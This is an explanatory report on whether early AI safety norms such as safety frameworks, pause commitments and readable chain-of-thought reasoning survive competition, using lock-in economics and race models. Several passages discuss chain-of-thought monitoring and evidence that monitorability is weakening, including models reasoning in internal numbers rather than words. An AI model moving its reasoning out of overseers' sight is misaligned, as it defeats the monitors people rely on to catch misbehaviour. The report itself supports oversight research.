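# Whether early AI safety norms persist or erode under competition and paradigm shifts

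## What is an early AI safety norm, and how can we tell whether it has lasted?

AI safety norms are shared expectations among developers about what a responsible developer does, whether or not anyone has written them down. The early norms formed between 2019 and 2025, most of them before any law required them. Developers came to expect a responsible company to test new models for dangerous abilities, publish the results, say in advance when it would add safeguards or stop, and keep a model's reasoning in a form people can read. Some people think these first norms become part of tools, laws and habits and shape what comes later, while others think competition between companies weakens them and new ways of building models make the old precautions obsolete.

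The norms apply chiefly to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, and to the frontier developers that build them. Developers train these models rather than write their behaviour by hand, and the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how. In pre-training, a developer runs billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound through a neural network, and an algorithm adjusts the strength of the network's internal connections (the weights) when the network makes mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then refines the model for use. One of its main techniques is reinforcement learning, in which the model receives a reward for desirable outputs and a penalty for undesirable ones. The reward can come from human ratings or from an automatic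 check, such as whether a mathematics answer is correct.

Developers have also trained models to write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with a riddle about something dark in the morning that sits up high until someone grinds it. A model without a chain of thought answered "sugar cube". A reasoning model listed pencil, coffee beans and candle, compared them with the clues, and chose the coffee bean. The chain of thought matters for safety as well as performance because people can read it and follow the steps to the answer.

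### Norms, commitments, practices and methods

A norm can outlast the promises and techniques that first shaped it, so this section distinguishes norms from commitments, practices and methods. A voluntary commitment is a public promise by a company that it is not legally required to make or keep. A practice is what the company's staff actually do across releases. A technical method is the procedure they use to do it, such as a set of test questions or an automated filter.

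For example, one norm is that a developer should find out whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, and add protection if it could. Anthropic (2023), which makes the Claude models, made this a voluntary commitment in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. It promised to test for warning signs and to meet a stricter set of safeguards, AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), once a model substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse. The company acted on this commitment in May 2025, when it switched on ASL-3 safeguards for the relevant models, including classifiers that screen user inputs and model outputs. It has kept working on these safeguards since.

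The method fared worse. Anthropic (2026) reported that by February 2026 its models passed most of the biology tests that staff could run quickly and easily, so those tests no longer supported a strong argument that the risk was low, though they did not show that it was high either. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Anthropic still tests its models and applies the safeguards.

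### The early norms and their dates

| Norm | Early date | What it asks of a developer |
|---|---|---|
| Staged release | February 2019 | Release a model in steps and study misuse between them |
| Model and system cards | 2019 | Publish a document on the model's training, test results and limits |
| Red-teaming | In written policy by September 2023 | Have testers attack the model in search of harmful behaviour |
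| Safety frameworks with capability thresholds | September 2023 | State in advance which dangerous abilities call for stronger safeguards |
| Pause commitments | September 2023 | Stop training or releasing models if those safeguards are not ready |
| Readable reasoning | July 2025 | Weigh the readability of the chain of thought when deciding how to train and release |

Staged release began with GPT-2, a text-writing model from OpenAI. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) recounts that the company feared people would use the model for fake news, impersonation and spam. It therefore released four sizes over nine months, from 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) in February 2019 to 1.5 billion in November. Between releases, staff watched online forums for signs of misuse and worked with four outside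 research groups. The Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington also released their GROVER model incrementally, and the company Hugging Face held back some of its internal models. This is roughly how a norm forms, with several groups taking up a similar practice although nobody required them to.

Staged release has changed since OpenAI staged GPT-2 by model size. Bengio and colleagues describe staging by audience, with access first for limited groups of users or only through a controlled online service. Staging by audience can also fail. In 2022, Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before releasing the weights, but the weights leaked 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

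The dates for cards and red-teaming are less exact. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards in a 2019 paper, and OpenAI published one for GPT-2 the same year. System cards extend the idea from a model to the whole product around it. Anthropic was already red-teaming when its September 2023 policy made expert red-teaming a condition for deploying ASL-3 models, so that date is when the practice entered the company's rules, not when it began.

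Safety frameworks have the clearest starting point. Anthropic based the levels in its policy on the American biosafety system for handling dangerous organisms. The policy set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards, and tied each one to specific measures. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 developers signed voluntary commitments to publish their own frameworks. In a November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) counted at least 12 companies with a framework, more than double the number a year earlier. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act as laws that built on such frameworks.

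In the same 2023 policy, Anthropic made the best-known pause commitment, promising to pause training or delay release "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply" with the safety procedures for the relevant level. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* calls this perhaps the most notable aspect of the policy. The company comprehensively rewrote the policy in February 2026.

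Readable reasoning is the youngest norm on the list. It began as a recommendation in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) by Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, who included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta writing in a personal capacity. They argued that on sufficiently hard tasks current models must use the chain of thought as working memory, and that people can by default understand what the models write there, so an automated monitor can read it for signs of intended misbehaviour. Monitorability means how well an overseer can tell what a model is doing from its reasoning, actions and outputs. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) also explains the term for non-specialists. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues asked developers to measure monitorability, publish the results in system cards, and take the scores into account when training and deploying models.

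### Three tests of persistence

Erosion can weaken what a norm requires, how far companies comply with it, or how much protection it gives. Each kind calls for different evidence, so there are three tests to apply:

1. Does the text still require it?
2. Do companies still do it?
3. Does it still protect?

A norm's text is the easiest part to check when companies publish it. Anthropic's dated list of policy versions shows nine between September 2023 and July 2026, the ninth being version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Interpreting a change is harder. In October 2024, the company disclosed that it had finished a round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline. The new version of the policy set the interval at six months, with the stated aim of avoiding rushed work. Readers could see this as loosening the rule or repairing it, and the wording alone can't settle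 which is right. Unchanged text doesn't prove much either, since a company can keep a requirement long after it stops producing useful information.

Conduct is harder to observe from outside. That October 2024 disclosure came from Anthropic itself. Bengio and colleagues find that external assessments of whether developers follow their frameworks remain limited because most frameworks are recent, public information is scarce, and no standard external audit exists. They also cite a study that found uneven fulfilment of earlier voluntary commitments. A company's silence is therefore poor evidence either way about whether it complied.

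Protection is the test that matters most to people outside the company, and a norm can fail it while passing the other two. GPT-2 is a small, clear example. In August 2019, two researchers who had been students at Brown University published a model similar to GPT-2, partly to show that they could. OpenAI kept to its stated policy and withheld its largest version until November, but during those months a determined person could get a comparable model elsewhere. Solaiman and colleagues concluded that secrecy was no longer a valid strategy once the smaller model had been described and released, because motivated people could replicate the rest. They did find minimal evidence of misuse over the nine months. That might mean the delay helped, or that there was little misuse to prevent at that level of ability, and the record does not show which.

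The same test applies to readable reasoning. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) tested frontier models and found that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had expected. A developer could keep monitoring every chain of thought and still catch less misbehavior than before.

### Why durability matters for the value of early work

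If norms vanish within a few years, early work on them buys a little time. If they last, it may shape how developers behave for decades. The philosopher William MacAskill offered a way to think about such differences in his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, and MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder (2022), in *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework*, gave it a formal version. Significance is the average value that a state of affairs contributes per unit of time. Persistence is how long it lasts. Contingency is how far it depended on the event or decision in question. The value of the event is the product:

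change in value = significance × persistence × contingency

In their worked example, a feature of the world could contribute 1, 2, 4 and 8 units of value in periods 1 to 4. The feature would have existed only in periods 2 and 3, but an event makes it exist in all four, so its persistence is 4 periods. Contingency is 1/2 because half of that duration is due to the event. Significance is 4.5, the average contribution in the two added periods. Multiplying the three gives 9, which matches the sum of the contributions in the added periods, 1 and 8.

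This basic version works best when an event mainly makes something last longer. MacAskill and colleagues also give a variant in which contingency is the share of total value that the event accounts for. This variant suits safety norms better because an early norm may differ in content from the one that would otherwise have come later.

The calculation below uses invented numbers for illustration. Suppose a norm yields a benefit of b per year from the day developers adopt it, and that without the early work a similar norm would have arisen after T years. The early norm lapses at a constant rate L, so it has a probability e^(−Lt) of surviving t years and lasts 1/L years on average. Suppose also that whatever ends the early norm would have ended or prevented the later one.

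For the first T years the alternative is no norm at all, so the full benefit counts for as long as the norm survives. Adding up b·e^(−Lt) from year 0 to year T gives the value of the head start:

head start = b(1 − e^(−LT))/L

After year T the world would have had a norm anyway, and only the difference between the two versions counts. If the early version is better by d per year, adding up d·e^(−Lt) from year T onwards gives:

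lasting difference = d·e^(−LT)/L

The results below use b = 1, d = 0.3 and T = 3, and are in units of one year of the norm's benefit.

| Lapse rate L | Average life | Head start | Lasting difference | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 per year | 2.9 years | 1.86 | 0.30 | 2.16 |
| 0.05 per year | 20 years | 2.79 | 5.16 | 7.95 |

The head start can never exceed 3, however durable the norm, because a substitute would have existed after three years, but the lasting difference has no such limit. With these values of b, d and T, the two parts are equal when the norm lasts about eleven years on average. Beyond that, the norm's content matters more than its early arrival. In MacAskill's terms, persistence rises sevenfold between the two rows while contingency falls from about 0.76 to 0.40, because most of a long-lived norm's life is in years when some version would have existed anyway. A constant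 lapse rate is a crude assumption, since real norms weaken gradually and a single change in training technique can undo several at once.

T is hard to know for any real norm, but it may have been short for safety frameworks. In its 2023 policy, Anthropic acknowledged a framework that the researcher Paul Christiano and ARC Evals, a model-testing group, were already developing, along with government proposals in Britain, the EU and the United States. Somebody else might well have introduced a similar framework soon, although Anthropic reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones within months of its own, and credits its example. If T is 1 instead of 3, the head start of the 20-year norm shrinks to 0.98 and the lasting difference grows to 5.71. When others are already developing an idea, then, nearly all the value of early work comes from getting the content right and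 making it last.

And d can be negative, because an early norm may establish a weak test or a clumsy rule and keep out a better one. With d = −0.3, the short-lived norm in the table still does net good, at 1.56, while the long-lived one does net harm, at −2.38. Bengio and colleagues warn policymakers that acting too early can entrench ineffective interventions. This is a form of lock-in, in which an early choice persists because switching has become too difficult. Korbak and colleagues raise the same concern about their own proposal. They write that a firm promise to preserve the chain of thought in its current form could hinder training methods that supervise a model's reasoning directly and might make it safer. They consider such methods plausible, though far from clear.

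## Why might the first safety practices become locked in?

Lock-in can happen without anyone planning it. The standard account is the economist W. Brian Arthur's model of two technologies that each improve as more people adopt them, in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). An earlier version, Arthur's *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), opens with an island where cars arrive almost all at once and drivers can use either side of the road. At first some keep left and some keep right. Once one side gets far enough ahead by chance, new drivers choose it too, and eventually everyone drives there, whether or not it is the better side.

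### Arthur's model with numbers

In the model, a long line of people each have to replace worn-out equipment with technology A or technology B. Half prefer A and half prefer B. They arrive in random order, and each makes one permanent choice. Their payoff depends partly on taste and partly on how many people have already adopted the technology they choose. A technology becomes more attractive as more people adopt it, because earlier users have found its faults and improved it. Economists call this effect increasing returns.

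The numbers below are invented. The taste gap is 4, and each earlier adopter adds 1.

| Adopter | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers A | 10 + number already using A | 6 + number already using B |
| Prefers B | 6 + number already using A | 10 + number already using B |

At first everyone picks the option they prefer. Suppose that after ten arrivals seven people use A and three use B. Someone who prefers B values A at 6 and B at 10, plus 1 for each earlier adopter, so the next such person would get 6 + 7 = 13 from A and 10 + 3 = 13 from B, a tie. But if someone who prefers A arrives first, A's lead grows from 4 to 5. The next person who prefers B then gets 14 from A and 13 from B, and picks A. Everyone after that also picks A, so the lead keeps growing. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* derives the lead needed for this lock-in, which is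 anything above the taste gap divided by the gain per earlier adopter, here 4 ÷ 1 = 4. If each earlier adopter added 2 instead, any lead above 2 would be enough.

Until then, each arrival is equally likely to move the lead up or down by one. If people who face a tie follow their own taste, an option that is one adopter ahead has a 60 percent chance of winning, and one that is three ahead has an 80 percent chance. If the options start level, one takes over after 25 arrivals on average. An observer who knows everyone's tastes and payoffs can predict that one option will take over, but not which.

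The winner can also be the worse option. In a simpler case, everyone has the same taste. A is worth 10, plus 1 for each earlier adopter, while B is worth 8, plus 2 for each earlier adopter. The first person picks A, which makes A still better for the second, and no one ever picks B. If everyone had chosen B, each person from the fourth onwards would have done better, and the eleventh would have received 28 instead of 20. Yet each person chose the option that was worth more to them at the time. A subsidy of slightly more than 2 would have moved the first person to B, but once ten people had chosen A, moving the eleventh would take more than 12.

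Some technologies have diminishing returns instead, so each new adopter makes them less attractive. Arthur gives the example of hydroelectric power, which becomes costlier as good dam sites run out. If each earlier adopter subtracts 1 from a technology's value in the table above, people who prefer A switch to B once A is more than 4 ahead, which shrinks A's lead. The market settles near an even split, and early accidents have no lasting effect.

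Arthur's result also depends on the benefits of adoption continuing to grow. He found that two technologies can share a market indefinitely if those benefits level off. The adopters in his model also cannot wait or refuse both options, whereas an AI developer choosing between two safety practices can adopt neither.

### The QWERTY keyboard and its critics

The best-known real case of lock-in is the typewriter keyboard. The economic historian Paul David, in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985), traces the layout to Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer who rearranged the keys to stop his machine's typebars from jamming. At the start of the 1880s, the United States probably had no more than about 5,000 QWERTY machines. Rival designs soon did without typebars. One rival keyboard had a home row of ten letters that can spell more than 70 percent of English words.

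Touch typing made QWERTY the standard keyboard layout. It appeared in the late 1880s, and typists learned it on QWERTY from the start. Typists then had good reason to learn the layout most offices owned, and offices had good reason to buy the one most typists knew. Manufacturers could rearrange keys cheaply, but typists could not easily relearn a layout, so between 1895 and 1905 the main makers of machines without typebars began offering QWERTY as an option.

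David thought the industry had settled on the wrong system. He cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s in which the Dvorak keyboard, a rival patented in the 1930s, repaid the cost of retraining typists within ten days. The economists Liebowitz and Margolis disputed this in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990) and found virtually no evidence that QWERTY was inferior.

*Typing Errors* (Reason, 1996) reexamines the Navy study. Fourteen typists retrained on Dvorak and gained 75 percent in speed, while 18 retrained on QWERTY and gained 28 percent. But the study compared the first test with the last for the Dvorak group, and the average of the first four tests with the average of the last four for the QWERTY group. Averaging the early tests, by itself, cut the measured QWERTY gain by almost half. August Dvorak, who owned the keyboard's patent, was the Navy's top expert in such studies, and by one account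 he ran the experiment himself.

Laboratory evidence also favours the critics. In market experiments, Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan found no case of participants staying with an inferior product, according to Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021).

The critics seem to be right that QWERTY is not much worse than Dvorak. Ergonomic studies have put Dvorak only about 2 to 6 percent ahead, which may not justify retraining. Still, QWERTY has lasted for about 150 years, long outliving the jamming typebars that led to its design. An early safety norm may likewise last whether or not it is the best one available.

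### From keyboards to institutions

In a 1995 article, Liebowitz and Margolis argued more broadly that markets prevent most mistakes of this kind. If an option is worse now but better in the long run, an investor can fund it, patent it and collect the later profits. The political scientist Paul Pierson, in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (2000), replied that this remedy hardly applies to institutions. Nobody can patent a better court system. Politicians also tend to have shorter time horizons than investors, competition does little to eliminate bad rules, and many political institutions are deliberately hard to change.

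Pierson takes four sources of increasing returns from Arthur's work: set-up costs, learning, coordination and expectations. The economist Douglass North had already argued that all four apply to institutions, and that sets of institutions reinforce one another because people adapt to them as a whole. He observed, for example, that people invest in becoming good pirates when the rules reward piracy.

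Safety frameworks look more like institutions than keyboards, because they come with responsible officers, reporting duties and internal reviews, and it is hard to tell from results whether they work. But Pierson puts legally binding rules at the centre of politics, and voluntary frameworks are not legally binding. A company can rewrite its own policy without outside approval. The case for lock-in therefore rests heavily on the four sources, which apply unevenly to frameworks, evaluation suites (the sets of tests a developer runs on its models) and training methods.

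**Set-up costs** favour whatever a developer has already built. GovAI reports that Holden Karnofsky, who led Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its policy, stressed the effort it had taken to implement the ASL-3 safeguards. The rewrite kept those safeguards, but a more demanding security standard, meant to stop states from stealing model weights, changed from a company promise to an industry-wide recommendation. This is what one would expect if developers tend to keep practices they have already paid for and resist those that require new spending. A framework document takes little work to replace, but an evaluation suite takes more work to build, and a training method can involve years of investment in code, data and specialised staff.

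**Learning** helps training methods most, since engineers find and fix problems every time they use one. The effect runs out for evaluation suites because models get better at passing a test while staff get better at running it, as happened with Anthropic's quick biology tests. Experience can also convince a company that its own framework is flawed. Anthropic decided that specifying safeguards for much more advanced models was too rigid. According to GovAI, it also argued that its old thresholds gave it a reason not to declare that it had crossed one, because crossing one could trigger very burdensome measures or a pause.

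**Coordination** matters when things have to fit together. The encyclopedia entry *Path Dependence* explains that a railway gains more from a track gauge when more of its connecting railways use it. Evaluation suites are partly similar, because test scores are easier to interpret when several developers report results on the same test, and an outside evaluator can reuse its tools. Training methods benefit from shared software and from researchers who already know them. Frameworks depend less on matching. Two companies' policies can both work with quite different thresholds, although the difference makes them harder to compare.

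**Expectations** can help entrench a practice before it has been shown to work. Arthur suggested that when returns increase strongly enough, a belief about which option will prevail can be self-fulfilling even if it has little basis. A developer that expected governments to require safety frameworks had a reason to write one early, and several laws did later build on these frameworks. Likewise, a company has a reason to adopt a test it expects regulators to ask about, and students have a reason to learn a training method they expect employers to want. But if developers start to believe that their rivals will drop a commitment, each has less reason to keep it.

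### Hardware and habits in AI research

Training methods have the best-documented history of lock-in within AI. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) uses the term "hardware lottery" for cases where a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Neural networks lost out for decades. Researchers had most of the necessary algorithms by the end of the 1980s, but the standard processors of the time were badly suited to multiplying large tables of numbers, which is most of what a neural network does. The popular AI programming languages, LISP and Prolog, suited rival methods based on logical rules.

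The change came from graphics processors (GPUs), which manufacturers had developed for video games and animation. In the 2000s researchers found that GPUs also trained neural networks well. In 2012 Google used 16,000 conventional processor cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later another team did the same task with two conventional cores and four GPUs.

Chip makers have since designed hardware around neural networks, and Hooker argues that this makes other ideas more expensive to try. Her example is capsule networks, an image-recognition design that runs reasonably well on conventional processors but very poorly on GPUs and other AI chips. When she wrote, a new chip typically cost $30–80 million and took two to three years to develop, so manufacturers preferred to build for uses that would last. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) similarly warns that hardware tuned to transformers,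 the design behind most current language models, could lead researchers to neglect text diffusion, which refines a whole passage over several steps instead of writing it in order.

A safety practice could benefit from this kind of inertia. Monitoring a chain of thought depends on models that write out their reasoning, so anything that keeps developers using such models helps keep the practice usable. The protection is limited, though, because chips constrain a model's broad design much more than its training. A developer could use the same GPUs to train a model that does more of its reasoning in internal numbers instead of words. Researchers can also influence hardware. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recommends that they write algorithms for hardware that is not yet widely available, which helps create a market for it. The hardware lottery that held back neural networks also ended, though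 it took decades.

Other examples from AI research are weaker. In an online discussion of lock-in among AI safety researchers, one participant pointed to Python, the dominant language in machine learning, which catches fewer errors in advance than stricter languages such as OCaml. They thought it was probably too late to change the choice and doubted that it mattered much for safety. They also suggested that researchers might get used to specifying a model's reward by hand, and that textbooks and software libraries would then make it harder to switch to potentially safer methods, such as learning the reward from human judgements. But they expected researchers to move quickly if a leading laboratory clearly showed that the alternative was better. Their doubt about lock-in has held up well, since rewards based on human ratings are now a standard part of training even though the older approach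 had a head start in textbooks and code.

Another participant in the discussion thought AI research would probably have arrived at something like today's methods anyway, while AI safety could easily have developed around different ideas. A poor training method shows up in a model's performance, but safety researchers get little clear feedback on which of their ideas work, so a poor safety concept may survive for years untested. Safety ideas can therefore persist by habit more easily than training methods, even though less equipment is built around them.

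### The spread of Anthropic's template

The best evidence of lock-in for safety norms themselves is the spread of safety frameworks. Eleven other companies have adopted one since Anthropic published the first in 2023, and many modelled theirs on it, according to GovAI. Later developers could start from its structure of capability thresholds and matching safeguards, which was easier than inventing their own. The order of events mattered, much as in Arthur's model. If another company had gone first with, say, a framework based on overall risk estimates, later companies might have copied that instead.

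The twelve documents could be similar because of a common source or a common promise, as well as the influence of the first example. Others were already developing the idea in 2023, and the Seoul signatories later promised to publish frameworks. Even if the later documents were copied from the first, the practice is locked in only if it has become hard to abandon.

Anthropic's conduct suggests that a company can abandon parts of the early template fairly easily. In February 2026 it dropped its pause commitment, stopped setting out safeguards two levels ahead and added regular reports on the overall risk from its models. It did not have to persuade the other eleven companies first, whereas a railway changing its gauge would have to persuade its neighbours. GovAI worries that other companies will now use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises, but also hopes that they will copy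 the new risk reports. If other companies do copy Anthropic in these ways, they are following a leader, and the template will last only as long as the leader keeps to it. The expectation that a serious developer publishes some kind of framework has proved harder to abandon than any particular content, since Anthropic rewrote its framework but did not withdraw it.

### Who gets the benefit?

All these comparisons with keyboards are weakened by a difference in who benefits. A typist who learns the common layout gets most of the benefit personally, through more job offers, but much of the benefit of a safety practice goes to other people, including rival developers, who would all suffer if a serious accident led to public alarm or sudden restrictions. Pierson notes that people generally receive the benefits of public goods whether or not they contribute, so each is tempted to let others contribute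 instead.

Another example with invented numbers shows how much this changes. Suppose there are ten developers. Each one that keeps a safety practice makes an accident less likely, which is worth 1 to each of the ten, but gives up 3 to do so. If all ten keep it, each ends up with 10 − 3 = 7, compared with 0 if none do. But a single developer that drops the practice gets back the 3 and loses only the 1 it received from its own contribution, so it gains 2. That gain is the same however many others keep the practice, so wide adoption does nothing to lock it in.

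Rivals that keep the practice can also affect a developer's choice in two opposing ways. Their care makes them slower, so a developer that cuts corners may win more of their customers. Suppose this adds 0.2 to the temptation for each such rival. These rivals may also produce shared tests, tools and trained staff that make the practice cheaper for everyone who uses it. Suppose this saves 0.5 for each such rival. The table gives a developer's net gain from keeping the practice compared with dropping it.

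| Rivals keeping the practice | Free-riding only | With customers to win | With customers to win and shared savings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| 6 | −2 | −3.2 | −0.2 |
| 7 | −2 | −3.4 | +0.1 |
| 9 | −2 | −3.8 | +0.7 |

If careful rivals mainly leave customers for a less careful developer to win, the practice has diminishing returns, and wide adoption makes it more tempting to drop. Formal models of AI races examine that temptation in more detail. If the shared savings outweigh the gain from winning those customers, the practice has increasing returns and can sustain itself once a developer has seven rivals that follow it. But if all ten developers follow it and three leave, each of the remaining seven has only six such rivals and does better by leaving too. It is also stable for no developer to adopt the practice, since one that adopts it alone loses 2. Arthur's adopters can't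 end up with neither technology, because they have to choose one.

Nobody has measured these effects for real safety practices, but Anthropic's revised policy gives some indication of how one company reasons. According to GovAI, Anthropic will now adopt certain stronger safeguards only if other companies do or if it has a clear lead. It also promises a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards when it has strong evidence that they are more effective and the costs are comparable. As written, the policy makes Anthropic more willing to act when rivals do, as in the last column of the table. Such a promise can raise standards when one company moves first, but it can also leave every company waiting for another to act.

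Some practices are probably more likely to become locked in than others. Training on human ratings makes a model more useful to customers as well as better behaved, so a developer has reason to keep it whatever its rivals do. Tests for dangerous capabilities bring less commercial benefit, though a company learns about its own product from them, and they get cheaper to run as others share their methods. A pause commitment has very little to hold it in place. It requires no equipment that would be wasteful to abandon, companies get almost no practice at carrying it out, and a company that pauses loses the most when its competitors carry on.

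## Why would competition wear a safety norm down?

A company that expects its rivals to overtake it has a reason to cut its precautions, and once it cuts them, its rivals have more reason to cut theirs. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modeled this mathematically in *Racing to the Precipice* and calculated the level at which the cuts would stop.

### A race for one prize

In the model, n teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability equal to the winner's s, and otherwise causes a disaster.

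A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research was close to this in 2013, since people knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount x, its chance of winning rises by x/µ, and winning in place of a rival is worth s × e. The cost is an extra risk x of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, which have probability 1/n. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

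s × e/µ = 1/n, which gives s = µ/(e × n)

If the formula gives more than 1, teams choose complete safety. With µ = 1 and e = 1, two teams settle at a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50 percent. Five teams settle at 0.2, which raises the chance of disaster to 80 percent. The two teams each expect a payoff of 0.25. If both had chosen complete safety, each would have had the same chance of winning and an expected payoff of 0.5.

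The table gives the chance of disaster for µ = 2, calculated from the paper's formulas.

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity between them raise the risk in this model. So does more information, which surprised Armstrong and colleagues. A team takes more risks when it knows it is weak, and so does a leader that knows a rival is close behind. This complicates AI safety norms, because publishing test results also reveals to rivals how capable a model is.

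Extra teams reduce the danger in only one case, when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. A weak, risk-taking team is then less likely to win. At µ = 5 and e = 0.5, the risk falls from 3 percent with two teams to 1.3 percent with five.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) fits a race model to published estimates, and its results depend heavily on the estimate used for the chance of catastrophe at full speed. If that chance is 75 percent, a common rule for all developers cuts it to 5.8 percent. If it is 25 percent, the rule cuts it to 3.8 percent, so the benefit of coordinating falls from 69 percentage points to 21. The model's percentages illustrate how it works and are not forecasts. Surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of only 5 to 10 percent, though not specifically for development at full speed.

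### Two companies and one norm

A smaller game shows more directly what would have to change for a norm to last. In it, two companies each decide whether to keep or drop a safety norm. The numbers are invented, and each cell gives the payoff to the company choosing the row.

| | Rival keeps the norm | Rival drops the norm |
|---|---|---|
| Keep | 3 | 0 |
| Drop | 4 | 1 |

Whatever its rival does, a company gets 1 more by dropping the norm than by keeping it. So both companies drop it and get 1 each, instead of the 3 each they could have had. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Persuading the companies that the norm is valuable doesn't help, because they already know they would both do better if both kept it.

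Now suppose that fines, liability or lost customers cut the payoff for dropping the norm alone from 4 to 2. Keeping the norm is now the best reply to a rival that keeps it (3 instead of 2), but dropping it is still the best reply to a rival that drops it (1 instead of 0). Both companies keeping the norm and both dropping it are therefore stable outcomes, and which one they reach depends on what they expect of each other. With these numbers, a company should keep the norm if it thinks its rival is at least 50 percent likely to keep it.

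To make a norm durable, a mechanism therefore has to bring the payoff for dropping it alone below 3. A penalty of 0.5 would leave that payoff at 3.5 and change nobody's choice. The mechanism must also give companies grounds to trust each other, unless it penalises every company that drops the norm. A fine of 2 on each of them would also cut the payoff for mutual dropping from 1 to −1, and keeping the norm would then be the better choice whatever the rival did. Customers can't easily penalise every company that drops the norm, because they need a safer company to switch to.

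Companies might even welcome such a penalty. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) proves that in some cases minimum safety rules make the product safer and benefit both the developer of a general model and the specialist that adapts it. Rational developers would then seek regulation, because it guarantees that the other party will also do its share. But in the same theoretical model, a weak minimum that applies only to the specialist can lead the general developer to invest less in safety, making the product less safe than with no rule at all.

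### Promises that depend on rivals

In both versions of the game, a company gets 0 if it keeps the norm and its rival doesn't. A rational company would therefore promise to keep the norm only if its rival does too. For this reason, some safety frameworks contain an escape clause that lets the company lower its safeguards if competitors do not match them.

Conditional promises can work in theory. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) explains that no one-sided promise leads to mutual cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma. In the first table, a rival that knows the other company will keep the norm can get 4 by breaking it. If each company instead commits to keep the norm on condition that the other makes the same commitment, a company gets 3 by committing and 1 by refusing. Cooperation is then stable, provided the commitments bind. A voluntary commitment doesn't bind in this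 sense, so after both companies have made one, each can still get 4 instead of 3 by quietly breaking it.

A conditional promise can also unravel when nobody has cheated. Suppose each company has a 5 percent chance each year of wrongly concluding that its rival has dropped the norm, and responds by dropping it too. Two companies have about a 60 percent chance of getting through five years without such a mistake. If ten companies each watch the other nine, they make 90 such judgements a year, and the chance of getting through even one year without a mistake is about 1 percent. Real companies would probably ask questions before reacting, and their mistakes would not be independent, but the number of judgements that could go wrong still grows quickly with the number of companies.

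*To regulate or not* (2019) models a race between developers that are always safe, always unsafe, or safe only if others are. Adding the third type did not change the conditions under which safe development won out. Larger groups needed regulation under a wider range of conditions, because they were more likely to include an unsafe developer that would win the race.

### Why companies might hold back anyway

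Armstrong's teams race once, but real companies release models repeatedly and can respond to what rivals did last time. Suppose the two companies in the first table choose again at every release whether to keep the norm, and each drops it for good once it sees the other drop it. A company that drops the norm first then gains 1 now and loses 2 at every later release. Dropping it leaves the company no better off overall if it values each release at least a third as much as the one before.

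Retaliation protects the norm only if rivals notice a violation soon enough and their response leaves the violator worse off. A company that values each release at 80 percent of the one before gains from dropping the norm if it can hide this for five releases, but not if it can hide it for only four. In the game that *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) uses to compare language models with human players, two unsafe companies earn 2.0 each per round, while two safe ones earn 1.0 each. A company whose rival retaliates by also developing unsafely therefore still earns more per round than if both had stayed safe. The only reason to stay safe in this game is a risk that builds up over time and falls on the unsafe company itself.

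Repeated play also fails if companies expect the race to end. A company that thinks its next AI model will settle the race has little reason to worry about later retaliation. Much of the disagreement between the two kinds of model is about whether the AI race will end, and nobody knows. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) combines them by letting firms compete repeatedly under the threat of a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits. It recounts that in September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slowing AI development so that safety work could catch up, and that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon voiced support. In the two-company game, too, both companies would prefer to slow down together. But a company gives up little by saying so, and each would still gain by being the one that doesn't slow down.

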